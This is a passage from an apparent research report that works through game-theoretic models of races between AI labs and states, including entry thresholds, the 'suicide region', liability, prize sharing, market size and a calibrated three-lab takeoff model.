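This depends on the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. The post's author notes in the comments that if the loser's AI can too, restraint may be the only equilibrium when the risk is high. In another of this report's own calculations, each builder independently causes a catastrophe with probability *p*. With the payoffs in the table, joining the race against a rival that is already building gives −9(2*p* − *p*²), and staying out gives −1 − 8*p*. Joining is better only if *p* is below one ninth (about 11%). Above that,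 a lab does better by holding back, whatever its rival does.

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), which models two players deciding whether to build AI that improves itself, also finds that the type of game depends on whether the builders' risks add up. The game is a prisoner's dilemma in one example where the risks add up, and a stag hunt in another where the risk is twice as large but doesn't add up.

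### How a less careful lab can gain by joining

The post gives both sides the same risk, so it can't be used to work out how much safer a newcomer must be. The calculations in this section are this report's own and give the two sides different risks. The rival, which is already building, causes a catastrophe with probability *r* if it wins, and the newcomer does so with probability *q* if it wins. For now, the calculations assume that joining doesn't shorten the timeline or change how careful the rival is.

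Let *W* be 1, *L* −1, *D* −9 and *r* 20%. If the newcomer stays out, the rival wins, which is worth 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−9) = −2.6 to the newcomer. If the newcomer joins and wins, its expected value is (1 − *q*) − 9*q* = 1 − 10*q*. If it joins and loses, it gets the same −2.6. Joining is therefore better than staying out when 1 − 10*q* is more than −2.6, which is when *q* is below 36%.

So a lab gains by joining even if it is considerably more dangerous than its rival, with a safety margin as low as −16 points. Its chance of winning does not affect this limit. An impartial judge would value a safe success equally whoever achieves it, and so would set *L* equal to *W*. For that judge, joining improves matters only if *q* is below 20%, which means the newcomer must be safer than the rival.

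The gap between 20% and 36% comes from enmity. On the scale used earlier, where a lab's own safe success is worth 1 and a catastrophe 0, these payoffs amount to an enmity of (*W* − *L*)/(*W* − *D*), or 0.2. The general rule is that joining pays if

*q* < *r* + *e*(1 − *r*).

At an enmity of 0.5, a newcomer facing the same rival would gain by joining at any risk up to 60%, and at an enmity of 1, at any risk below 100%. A lab doesn't need to be especially hostile to make this mistake, since a lab with an enmity of 0.2 regards a rival's safe success as four fifths as good as its own.

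Adding acceleration and corner-cutting doesn't remove the gap. In the earlier example with a 25% chance of winning and three lost months, a newcomer needed a safety margin of 18 points to leave the total probability of catastrophe unchanged. Its own payoff, calculated as before but with an enmity of 0.2, breaks even at a margin of about −1 point. A lab that sincerely asked whether joining was worthwhile, but valued its own success slightly more than anyone else's, would overlook almost all of the harm.

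A careful lab can also start a race that two careless ones would have avoided. With the same payoffs, two labs that each carry a 20% risk of catastrophe can hold back in equilibrium, since building alone is worth −1 to either. Now suppose one lab reduces its risk to 5%. Building alone is then worth 0.5 to it, so it builds whatever its rival does. The rival gets −1.4 by staying out and −1.2 by joining, so it joins. The probability of catastrophe rises from zero to 12.5%, and both labs are worse off than if neither had built. The careful lab would have done better by committing not to build, provided its rival believed the commitment.

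### Moving money from safety to speed

Once in the race, a lab has to decide how much safety to give up for a better chance of winning. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* derives its funding rule by asking what happens when a team moves a little money from safety to speed. Let *s* be the probability that the team's AI is safe if it wins, and *t* the same probability for its rival. The team's expected payoff is

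*ws* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *e*)*t*.

Suppose the move raises *w* by Δ*w* and lowers *s* by Δ*s*. The extra wins gain the team [*s* − (1 − *e*)*t*]Δ*w*, while the loss of safety in the races it would have won anyway costs it *w*Δ*s*. Dividing both by *s*Δ*w* gives the condition stated earlier, that the move pays if

(Δ*s*/*s*)/(Δ*w*/*w*) < 1 − (1 − *e*)*t*/*s*.

Suppose a careful team is 90% safe and its rival is 80% safe. By this report's arithmetic, if the careful team has no enmity toward the rival, it should accept a 1% fall in its own safety only if that raises its chance of winning by more than 9%. With an enmity of 0.2, a rise of 3.5% is enough.

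If the rival is careful enough, the right-hand side is negative. The team should then move money to safety even though this makes it less likely to win. With an enmity of 0.2, this happens when the rival is more than 1.25 times as likely to produce a safe AI as the team is.

The post also considers a team with no enmity that faces a reckless rival. The team starts with a low chance of winning and a large safety margin. As it moves money to speed, its chance of winning rises linearly toward 50% and its safety margin falls linearly to zero. The team should move money to speed as long as its chance of winning is below 25%, however reckless the rival is. The post first gave the wrong condition, which a reader corrected in the comments.

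In the break-even formula, the team is maximizing *w·m*, the amount by which its participation lowers the risk. With a 10% chance of winning and a margin of 20 points, it lowers the risk by 2 points. If it moves money to speed until its chance is 25%, its margin falls to 12.5 points, but it lowers the risk by about 3.1. So a lab that cares only about avoiding catastrophe can have a good reason to become less safe after joining. But the rule treats the rival's safety and the arrival date of decisive AI as fixed. Assuming each lost month adds 1 point of risk, the extra spending on speed would cancel the 1.1-point gain if it brought decisive AI forward by about five weeks.

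### Why a larger catastrophe doesn't deter

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, studied a pre-emption game, in which each of two players decides when to act and the first to act takes most of the prize. The players are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the cognitive work humans do. Safety research continues until someone deploys, and the probability that the system is safe, π, rises with the time spent on it:

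π = 1 − exp(−λ × time),

where λ is the speed at which researchers learn about safety.

A safe AGI is worth *V*, and deploying it costs *I*. The leader gets a share 1 − *S* of the value and the follower gets *S*, which Tan expects to be close to zero. A catastrophe costs each player *C*. The payoffs are

leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*C* − *I*,

follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*C*.

A player deploys once leading is better than following. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)*C*, is the same in both payoffs and cancels, so the player deploys when *V* reaches

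*I*/[(1 − 2*S*)π].

This threshold doesn't contain *C*, so the players deploy at the same point whether a catastrophe would be bad or ruinous. *C* does affect whether the leader can expect to gain anything by deploying. Its expected payoff is positive only when *V* is above

[*I* + (1 − π)*C*]/[(1 − *S*)π].

Between the two thresholds lies what Tan calls the suicide region, where players deploy although they expect to lose by it. Suppose that deployment costs 1, a catastrophe costs 20, the system is 80% safe and the winner takes everything. The players deploy once AGI is worth 1.25, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only above 6.25. If AGI is worth 3, the leader expects to lose 2.6 and the follower expects to lose 4, so each would rather lead. Doubling the cost of a catastrophe to 40 raises the upper threshold to 11.25 and leaves the lower one where it was. (The figures here and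 in the rest of the discussion of Tan's model are this report's own.)

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. In a standoff, a country that holds its fire avoids the war, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. In the AGI game, a player that waits still suffers the catastrophe if its rival's system is unsafe. *D* dropped out for the same reason in the case of a lab whose rival was already building.

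A well-meaning lab deploys even sooner, which is the "Saviour's Trap" mentioned earlier. Suppose a player believes that its own system is safe with probability π₁ and its rival's with the lower probability π₂. The expected losses no longer cancel, and in a winner-takes-all race the threshold becomes

[*I* − *C*(π₁ − π₂)]/π₁.

The riskier a player thinks its rival is, the sooner it deploys. Both the December 2025 draft and the May 2026 revision, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, contain this result. In the example, a player that thinks its rival is 77% safe deploys once AGI is worth 0.5, rather than waiting until it is worth 1.25. If it thinks its rival is 75% safe, it would deploy even a system worth nothing, just to keep its rival from deploying first.

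A larger *C* now makes the player deploy sooner still. According to Tan, a limited AI accident that frightened everyone would do little to slow a race between equally safe players, and would accelerate the race if each player thinks itself the safer one. An accident could still help if it led governments to change the payoffs or each side to expect restraint from the other.

Whether deploying first lowers the risk depends on when the rival would have deployed. If the rival would deploy a 77% safe system today, a lab that deploys an 80% safe one first lowers the risk by 3 percentage points. If the rival would have waited, though, the lab has cut short the safety research. Suppose both have spent two years on safety and continue to learn at the speed that made the lab's system 80% safe. The rival's risk would then fall from 23% to 20% in about two months. If the rival would have waited longer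 than that, the careful lab's early deployment makes a catastrophe more likely.

### Liability and sharing the prize

A penalty that falls only on the leader does not cancel. If the leader must pay *P* when its system is unsafe, the players deploy when *V* reaches

[*I* + (1 − π)*P*]/[(1 − 2*S*)π].

In a winner-takes-all race, a penalty of *C* is enough to stop players from deploying at an expected loss. Under the stricter standard in the May 2026 draft, players should deploy only when their joint payoff is positive. Since the two players together lose 2*C* in a catastrophe, this standard requires a penalty of 2*C*. In the example, the penalty is 40, and players wait until AGI is worth 11.25. The December 2025 draft had a different formula, which implied that a winner-takes-all race needed no penalty.

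Nobody could collect a penalty after a catastrophe that killed everyone. Tan therefore proposes that developers post collateral in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whatever happens afterward. Tan concedes that no company or state could post twice the cost of global ruin. Smaller amounts would still delay deployment and would suit accidents the world could survive.

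Sharing the prize works by making it less attractive to be first. Players stop deploying at an expected loss when the follower's share reaches

*S* = (1 − π)*C*/[*I* + 2(1 − π)*C*].

In the example, the loser's share is 44%, which also makes both rivals wait until their joint payoff is positive. The worse the catastrophe, the closer this share must be to one half. This is a demanding version of a windfall clause, because the winner would have to guarantee its rival almost as much as it kept, and the rival would have to believe that the winner would pay.

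*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) corrects Tan's condition for when the region exists. *C* must be greater than *IS*/[(1 − 2*S*)(1 − π)], so in a winner-takes-all race any cost of catastrophe is enough unless the system is perfectly safe. Kapelko also proposes a voluntary scheme in which an intermediary would help labs share computing power and data and would charge a fee for each deal. Because such deals speed up AI, the fee would equal the extra expected damage, which is the months lost times the damage per lost month. The money would pay for safety research until the two thresholds met.

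The scheme could backfire if the research it funded also made AI more capable. Kapelko shows that the region closes in finite time only if this effect is small enough. Until it closes, each deal brings AGI closer, so the intermediary would be in the same position as a careful lab that hopes its safety work will make up for the time lost.

### Whether the race is already under way

In other two-player models, a worse catastrophe does encourage restraint. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries each choose between a normal and an accelerated program. One of them is certain to develop AGI. The first to do so receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose *C* because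 of the added danger.

Accelerating alone raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), where *x* is the slower country's chance of winning and *A* and *B* are the values of coming first and second. If this gain is more than the shared cost *C*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, both countries going slowly is also an equilibrium. For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, the gain is 2, so both going slowly is an equilibrium if *C* is above 2. In a repeated version of the game, restraint is easier to sustain while AGI seems far off.

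Abraham and colleagues agree with Tan about what happens once a rival has accelerated. Both countries then bear the shared harm *C* whatever the second country does, so *C* doesn't affect its choice, and it still gains 2 by accelerating too. Their model assumes that a second accelerating country adds no danger of its own, which they list as a limitation. That assumption leaves out most of the harm a newcomer could do. In the example, if a second accelerating country added more than 2 to the shared harm, it would do better to go slowly even when its rival did not.

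Tan attributes the disagreement to timing. Abraham and colleagues describe players who have not yet started to race, whereas in Tan's game the opponent accelerates by default. This also explains why Tan gives liability much more weight than an agreement to pause, since a promise of restraint achieves nothing if the rival will deploy anyway.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that two countries would both rather avoid the race. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but argue that an AI able to defeat a superpower would be just as dangerous if its makers lost control of it. A country about to build one might also provoke its rivals to attack first, and even a successful project could put enough power in a few hands to end democracy at home. They call this situation a trust dilemma, also known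 as a stag hunt.

In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. By this report's arithmetic, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an agreement could work even if the inspections to verify it were far from perfect. They also expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That is less reassuring when the rivals are companies, because their commercial products may come from the same research as the dangerous systems.

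Even so, Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a country builds superintelligence. The United States is close to building it and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it. The United States considers Chinese control as bad as a catastrophe, so it prefers the 10% risk. Someone concerned only with catastrophe would multiply the 20% by the chance that China would lose control. By this report's calculation, building lowers the risk only if that chance is above 50%, a safety margin of more than 40 percentage points. The margin has to be this large because China probably won't build superintelligence if the United States holds back.

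In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) begin with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and revise them. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. They first lower the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1. One reason is that if AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it. Another is that safety tests are of little use to a country that can't risk stopping when a system fails them.

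After this change the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that races alone still does best. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower that payoff from 4 to 3 because being first may not bring lasting dominance. Rivals could steal the leading system or sabotage the data centers that run it, and a small lead might not be decisive. If the other side holds back, racing and holding back now have the same payoff, so mutual restraint is barely stable with these numbers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have strengthened the case for restraint by also lowering the lone racer's payoff to reflect the danger it creates for itself.

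They take no position on whether a country should race if its rival will race regardless. They consider this unrealistic, and in 2025 they denied that a race to AGI was under way. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers published their models for anyone to download. They argue that a country that starts racing could set off a race by persuading its rival that restraint is hopeless.

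That evidence is mainly about governments, and companies may be racing even if countries are not. Abraham and colleagues mention that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin urged the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI. But a company can be working as fast as it can and still be willing to slow down if its competitors do. A newcomer's decision to join depends on what its rivals would do if it stayed out.

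*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race in which one country has a head start, luck affects who wins, and the harm from losing control can exceed the benefit of winning. It argues that self-interest could lead both countries to a moratorium. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models a single-round game between the United States and China and finds a bleaker equilibrium, where each side sabotages the other even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

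The risk a newcomer can have without making the race more dangerous depends on how likely its rival is to build anyway. Suppose, as before, that the rival's risk *r* is 20%, and that it builds with probability *b* if the newcomer stays out. The total risk is then *br*. If a newcomer with risk *q* builds and this doesn't affect the rival's decision, the newcomer is the only builder with probability 1 − *b* and otherwise wins half the time. The total risk becomes (1 − *b*)*q* + *b*(*q* + *r*)/2, which is no higher than before if *q* is at most *br*/(2 − *b*). If the newcomer's entry instead makes the rival certain to build, the total risk is (*q* + *r*)/2, and the limit is *q* = (2*b* − 1)*r*. With the earlier payoffs, and the rival's decision unaffected, the newcomer gains by building if 1 − 10*q* is greater than −2.6*b*/(2 − *b*). The table, calculated for this report, shows the highest risk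 the newcomer can have in each case.

| Chance that the rival builds anyway | Newcomer gains | Total risk doesn't rise | Total risk doesn't rise, if entry makes the rival certain to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36% | 20% | 20% |
| 80% | 27% | 13% | 12% |
| 50% | 19% | 7% | 0% |
| 20% | 13% | 2% | none |

If the rival is certain to build, a newcomer only has to be slightly safer than the rival to lower the total probability of catastrophe. If the rival has a 50% chance of building, a newcomer with a 10% risk, half its rival's, gains by joining but raises the total from 10% to 12.5%. If the rival also decides that restraint is pointless because the newcomer has joined, the total rises to 15%, and even a perfectly safe newcomer would leave it at 10%.

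## A cautious entrant in a market with scarce resources

The two-player calculations gave the newcomer a single rival and left out where its staff and chips came from. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model an industry with many firms and scarce resources, and consider a deliberately cautious public entrant. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the probability of catastrophe but delays arrival. The paper's public abstract gives the results, and UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, adds some of the reasoning, but neither includes equations.

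### Dividing the same resources among more firms

When more firms split a fixed pool of resources, a larger share of it goes toward speed. This shift brings AGI sooner and raises the conditional risk (the probability of catastrophe, given that someone reaches AGI).

This small model is the report's own, not the economists', but it produces the same pattern and shows one way the results can arise. Each firm puts a share *z* of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. Its chance of reaching AGI at any moment is proportional to the resources it puts into speed, and if it gets there first, it causes a catastrophe with probability *z*. A firm values its own safe success at 1, a rival's at 0 and a catastrophe at −1. Reaching AGI first is therefore worth (1 − *z*) − *z* = 1 − 2*z*. Let *U* be the firm's expected payoff while the race is still on.

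Suppose a firm raises *z* by a tiny amount ε. Its extra chance of reaching AGI is proportional to ε, and getting there is worth 1 − 2*z* instead of the *U* it would expect if the race went on. But the chance it already had, which is proportional to *z*, is now worth 2ε less. Gain and cost are equal when

1 − 2*z* − *U* = 2*z*, so *z* = (1 − *U*)/4.

A firm with good prospects goes slowly, and a firm with poor prospects hurries. More rivals make every firm's prospects worse.

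Suppose the industry's whole pool would produce AGI in two years on average if spent on speed, and firms discount the future at 5% a year. With *n* equal firms, *U* is [(1 − *z*)/*n* − *z*] × 10*z*/(10*z* + 1), where the the second factor discounts for the wait. Solving the two equations together gives the values in the table. The last column shows the results when every firm has four times the resources.

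| Firms | Years until AGI | Catastrophe | Each firm's payoff | Catastrophe with four times the resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8 | 14.5% | 0.42 | 9.0% |
| 2 | 9.0 | 22.1% | 0.12 | 20.8% |
| 3 | 8.0 | 25.0% | 0 | 25.0% |
| 6 | 7.2 | 27.9% | −0.12 | 28.9% |
| 10 | 6.9 | 29.1% | −0.16 | 30.4% |

Adding a second firm does more damage than adding the next eight combined. The assumption of a fixed pool of resources also matters, since a real entrant may bring its own. Gan gives each lab separate computing power, and in the calibrated cases total risk still rises as labs are added, even where each lab slows down.

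### The critical market size

When the number of firms exceeds what Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the critical market size, firms race at an expected loss. In the small model the critical size is three firms, because setting *U* to zero gives *z* = 1/4, and (1 − *z*)/*n* equals *z* when *n* is 3. If a firm's loss from a catastrophe is twice its gain from winning, the critical size falls to 2.5, so three firms race at an expected loss.

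With six firms, each expects to lose 0.12. All six would be better off if none of them raced, but a single firm that gave up on AGI would expect to lose 0.20, because the other five would continue.

Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support industry-wide rules because common constraints relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in January 2026 Hassabis was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered "I think so." Amodei agreed but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement." These statements fit the model but are weak evidence for it, because a company gives up little by endorsing a pause that nobody expects.

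The critical size also determines whether more resources make the industry safer. Extra resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. Below the critical size, firms expect to gain from AGI, so its earlier arrival gives each firm more to lose from recklessness and shifts it toward safety. Above the critical size, firms expect to lose, and an earlier arrival makes each one more eager to be the winner. Limiting access to chips could therefore raise the conditional risk in an industry with few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

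In the small model, though, quadrupling the resources of six firms adds only one point of conditional risk, while cutting the wait for AGI from 7.2 years to 1.7. Anyone who thinks that losing months before AGI is dangerous would worry more about the shorter wait.

### Why a promise of caution can slow rivals

The rule *z* = (1 − *U*)/4 suggests why one firm's convincing commitment to caution could slow its competitors. As in the 2013 model, losing to a safer firm is less bad, so the competitors' prospects improve and they have less reason to hurry. According to UChicago Harris, everyone can end up better off.

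Suppose one of three firms in the small model commits to spending only 20% on speed. The other two cut their spending on speed from 25% to 24.4%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 25% to 23.1%. The committed firm's payoff rises from zero to 0.001, while each rival's rises to 0.026. If the firm went below about 19%, it would be worse off than if it had promised nothing. A profit-seeking firm would therefore offer only a little restraint, and its competitors would get most of the benefit. It would also be tempted to break its commitment, because once the others have slowed down, its best choice is to return to almost 25%.

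Fudenberg and Koh describe the economists' model as static, meaning firms decide once and for all. A real lab can break its word later. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms keep advancing until each chooses to stop for good. If each sees at once when the other stops, and the danger eventually outweighs the profit from going further, both stop by a definite point. A firm is willing to stop there because its rival will see it and stop too.

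If news that a firm has stopped travels slowly enough, racing forever can be an equilibrium, in which catastrophe is certain. Each firm would also rather stop second. Somewhat faster monitoring can even make an early stop less likely, because a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. Still faster monitoring restores the early stop. If a firm thinks it too likely that its rival will never stop, every equilibrium ends in catastrophe. So a careful lab's promise is of little use unless its rivals can check it quickly and believe that others will respond.

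### What a cautious public lab has to do

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public entrant can improve welfare "in some environments," but the abstract does not specify which ones. UChicago Harris describes a government-sponsored project that puts safety ahead of speed, offers a safer route to AGI and encourages private firms to be more careful.

The small model can show what such a result might depend on. Suppose a public lab the size of one private firm joins an industry of three firms and spends 10% of its resources on speed, which is close to the share that minimizes the probability of catastrophe. Spending nothing on speed would be useless, because the lab would never win.

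Let *c* be the public lab's speed share. If it brings new resources, a private firm's payoff is

*U* = (*z* − 4*z*² − *c*²)/(3*z* + *c* + 0.3),

where the 0.3 comes from discounting. The probability of catastrophe is (3*z*² + *c*²)/(3*z* + *c*), which weights each lab's risk by its chance of winning. The 0.3 becomes 0.4 if the public lab instead takes a quarter of every firm's resources. If it replaces one of the firms, the terms for that firm drop out.

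| Public lab | Private firms' speed share | Catastrophe | Years until AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 25.0% | 8.0 |
| Brings new resources | 25.3% | 23.5% | 7.0 |
| Takes a quarter of each firm's resources | 25.2% | 23.5% | 9.3 |
| Replaces one firm | 23.3% | 20.9% | 10.6 |

If the public lab uses new resources, it lowers the conditional risk by 1.5 points but brings AGI forward by a year. At the earlier illustrative rate of 1 point per lost month, six weeks of acceleration would cancel the benefit. If the lab instead hires researchers and buys chips that the firms would otherwise have used, it lowers the risk by the same amount and delays AGI by 16 months. The difference in timing would shrink if chipmakers responded to the new customer by producing more.

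By the welfare measure, however, arriving earlier can be a gain. If the risk is 23.5% and waiting would not reduce it, arriving sooner is better as long as a catastrophe is less than about 3.3 times as bad as success is good.

Unless it replaces a firm, this public lab makes the private firms slightly less careful, which is the opposite of what the economists describe. The private firms slow down only if they would rather see the public lab win than let the race continue. With three firms, the race is worth zero to each and a public win is worth −0.1 because some risk remains, so they don't slow down. With six firms, the race is worth −0.12 to each, so the same public lab slows them down, but by less than a tenth of a point.

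A public lab could get a larger response from private firms by sharing the benefits of AGI. If each private firm values the lab's safe success half as much as its own, the three firms cut their speed share to 24.0%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 22.3%, even when the lab brings new resources. As in the 2013 model, the result depends heavily on how much rivals would mind losing to the newcomer.

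### A private lab that needs revenue

A government can pay for a lab that spends 10% of its resources on speed. A private lab needs customers, who want capable models, and investors, who want a return. Suppose that these pressures force an otherwise identical newcomer to spend 20% on speed. In the small model, the three incumbents then raise their own spending on speed to 26.0% of their resources. The probability of catastrophe falls only from 25% to 24.8%, which is a poor trade for AGI arriving in 6.1 years instead of 8.0. The private lab would also find it harder to share the benefits of AGI, since it has promised much of them to its investors.

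Revenue gives a lab another way to pay for safety. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, divides a lab's computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Moving computing power from customers to safety doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, but taking it from capability research delays them.

Gan's baseline covers the takeoff period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early in that period, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a less dangerous version. But in the model, a regulator makes this choice and limits how much customers lose. A young lab that turned customers away to do safety research might not be able to afford its next chips.

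The economists' case for a cautious public entrant therefore applies to a private lab only if the lab can stay cautious while earning money and draws its resources mostly from less careful firms. A lab that attracts new investment to the industry fails the second condition.

Competition can also produce too little entry. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can cause premature deployment, but firms may also hold back to learn from a rival's experiments. They measure both distortions against the firms' joint profit, so too little entry in their sense doesn't mean that another lab would lower the probability of catastrophe.

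### Sharing discoveries to keep a rival out

Instead of racing against newcomers, a careful developer that is already ahead can offer them knowledge in exchange for staying out. Stafford and Trager (2022) model this bargain between two states in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In each period, a state can pay for research that may produce a discovery. Any discovery may be transformative AI, which ends the race and gives the winner a lasting advantage. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both states.

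Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the bargain, they race. The laggard gets useful technology without doing the research, and the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first.

The bargain also prevents accidents. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a state that does research has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being transformative AI. By this report's calculation, a state researching alone needs 25 periods on average to reach transformative AI (1 ÷ (0.4 × 0.1)). If a laggard too far behind to catch up also raced, it would double the expected number of accidents without shortening that time.

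In this example, the deal works only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the lead is one, the laggard prefers to race, and if it is three or more, the leader has so little to fear that it stops sharing. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing from 4 per period to 1, the deal fails at every gap because the leader no longer fears a race enough to share. In other cases, where ordinary AI advances are worth less, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up with or without a deal.

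Money can be less effective than shared discoveries at persuading a laggard to stay out of the race. If the leader pays the laggard, the gap between them keeps growing until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this may refuse the deal. Sharing discoveries keeps the laggard close enough to punish a broken promise. For some parameter values, a sharing agreement holds even if the laggard can do research in secret, or if the leader can hide its discoveries.

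Stafford and Trager compare the bargain to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Alliances and security guarantees, along with the treaty, helped keep that number low. Some studies find that countries that received civilian assistance were more likely to pursue weapons, so sharing technology can help a rival as well as restrain it.

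Unlike joining a race, the bargain removes a competitor and doesn't require a careful leader to go faster. It also guarantees that the leader wins, which is good only if the leader is the safer of the two. We can't use the model to test that, because its accidents are repeated losses that both states survive, and its transformative AI carries no risk of catastrophe. Gan considers a more complete form of sharing, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, so the incentive to race disappears, but real labs publish late and keep some findings private.

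A careful group that has not yet joined the race cannot offer this bargain, since it has no lead to share. It also cannot credibly threaten to race recklessly unless others behave, because it would not want to carry out the threat. Stafford and Trager suggest, as an idea for future models, that such a group could instead promise to help whichever competitor is safest. If the competitors believed the promise, then even before the group spent anything, it might deter them from cutting corners.

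## A calibrated race between three labs

Gan's November 2026 model follows competing labs month by month through the takeoff period and takes its main numbers from a published scenario. It quantifies how much a lab gains by arriving a month earlier and how much danger this adds for everyone, so it can be used to calculate how much one careful lab can change by slowing down.

### Speed, knowledge and danger

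Each lab has its own chips. At full speed, it spends 50% of its computing power on capability research, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers. Better AI speeds up research, so the same computing power produces ten times as much progress at the end of the takeoff period as at the beginning. A lab at full speed takes 18 months in total, but only about three months for the second half of the progress.

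A lab that halves the share of its computing power spent on research, from 50% to 25%, arrives only about four months later. The delay is short partly because quadrupling the computing power spent on research only doubles the pace. Each lab's total computing power also doubles every six months whatever the lab does, so a slower lab has more chips when it reaches the later stages.

The hazard comes from having a dangerous system in use, which adds risk every month, and from training a more capable system whose properties nobody knows yet, which adds risk with each increase in capability. At full speed the two contribute equally, and three quarters of the hazard comes in the last three months. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both. A year of it at the 5% share cuts the hazard at every later stage by almost two thirds.

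A month of delay therefore gives researchers more time to learn, but it also means another month of exposure. Gan calls the net reduction in cumulative hazard the value of a month, *V*. If *x* is the share of computing power that goes to capability research, then

*V*(*x*) = *H*′(*x*)/τ(*x*),

where *H*′ is the rate at which cumulative hazard rises with *x*, and τ is the rate at which the arrival date moves forward. At full speed, the extra knowledge from one more month removes 10.8 points of cumulative hazard and the extra exposure adds 2.6. After rounding, *V* is about 8.3% a month.

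Unlike *V*, the *v* in the break-even formula is measured in percentage points of probability. When the probability of catastrophe is 75%, a *V* of 8.3% means that a month's delay by every lab lowers that probability by about 2 points. *V* is smaller for slower labs because they have already learned more and have less hazard left to remove. At a research share of 11%, *V* is 5% a month.

### What a lab gains by arriving early

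Each of the *N* labs chooses one research share for the whole takeoff period, and maximizes

exp(−*H*) × exp(−*rT*) × (*B* + Π*p*).

The first factor is the probability that no lab causes a catastrophe, where *H* is now the whole industry's cumulative hazard. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. The second factor discounts at a rate *r* of 0.25% a month until the lab arrives at date *T*. In the third, *B* is the lab's value even if a rival leads the market, Π is the prize for leading it, and *p* is the lab's chance of winning that prize.

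Arriving early raises *p*. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by *e*^κ, where κ is 0.075. A lab that is a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with a third if all three are level. If every lab arrived a month earlier, no lab's chance would change.

In the baseline, the prize is three times *B*, so a loser ends up with a quarter of what the winner has. This is an enmity of 0.75 on the scale used earlier.

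### The two hurdles

Suppose all the labs are moving at the same speed, and one speeds up enough to arrive a month earlier. Its own hazard rises by *V*. Since each lab contributes 1/*N* of the industry's hazard, the total rises by *V*/*N*.

In return, the lab saves a month of discounting, worth *r*. Its chance of winning also rises by κ*p*(1 − *p*), which is κ(*N* − 1)/*N*² when the labs are level. Multiplying this by the prize and dividing by the lab's expected value, *B* + Π/*N*, gives a proportional gain of κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*. Here π is Π/(Π + *NB*), the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. The lab has no reason to go faster or slower when cost and gain are equal:

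*V*/*N* = *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, so *V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

This is the racing hurdle, the minimum value another month of delay must have for a lab to accept it. With three labs and π at one half, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month.

Suppose that a common rule sets the same research share for all the labs to maximize their joint payoff. The rule moves every arrival date together, so no lab gains a larger share of the prize by speeding up, and the whole increase in hazard counts. The labs should then keep slowing down until *V* = *r*, which is 0.25% a month, or 1/33 of the racing hurdle.

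| Three labs | Hurdle per month | Research share | Takeoff period | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each counts all its own hazard | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Racing, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(The 37 months is this report's calculation from Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

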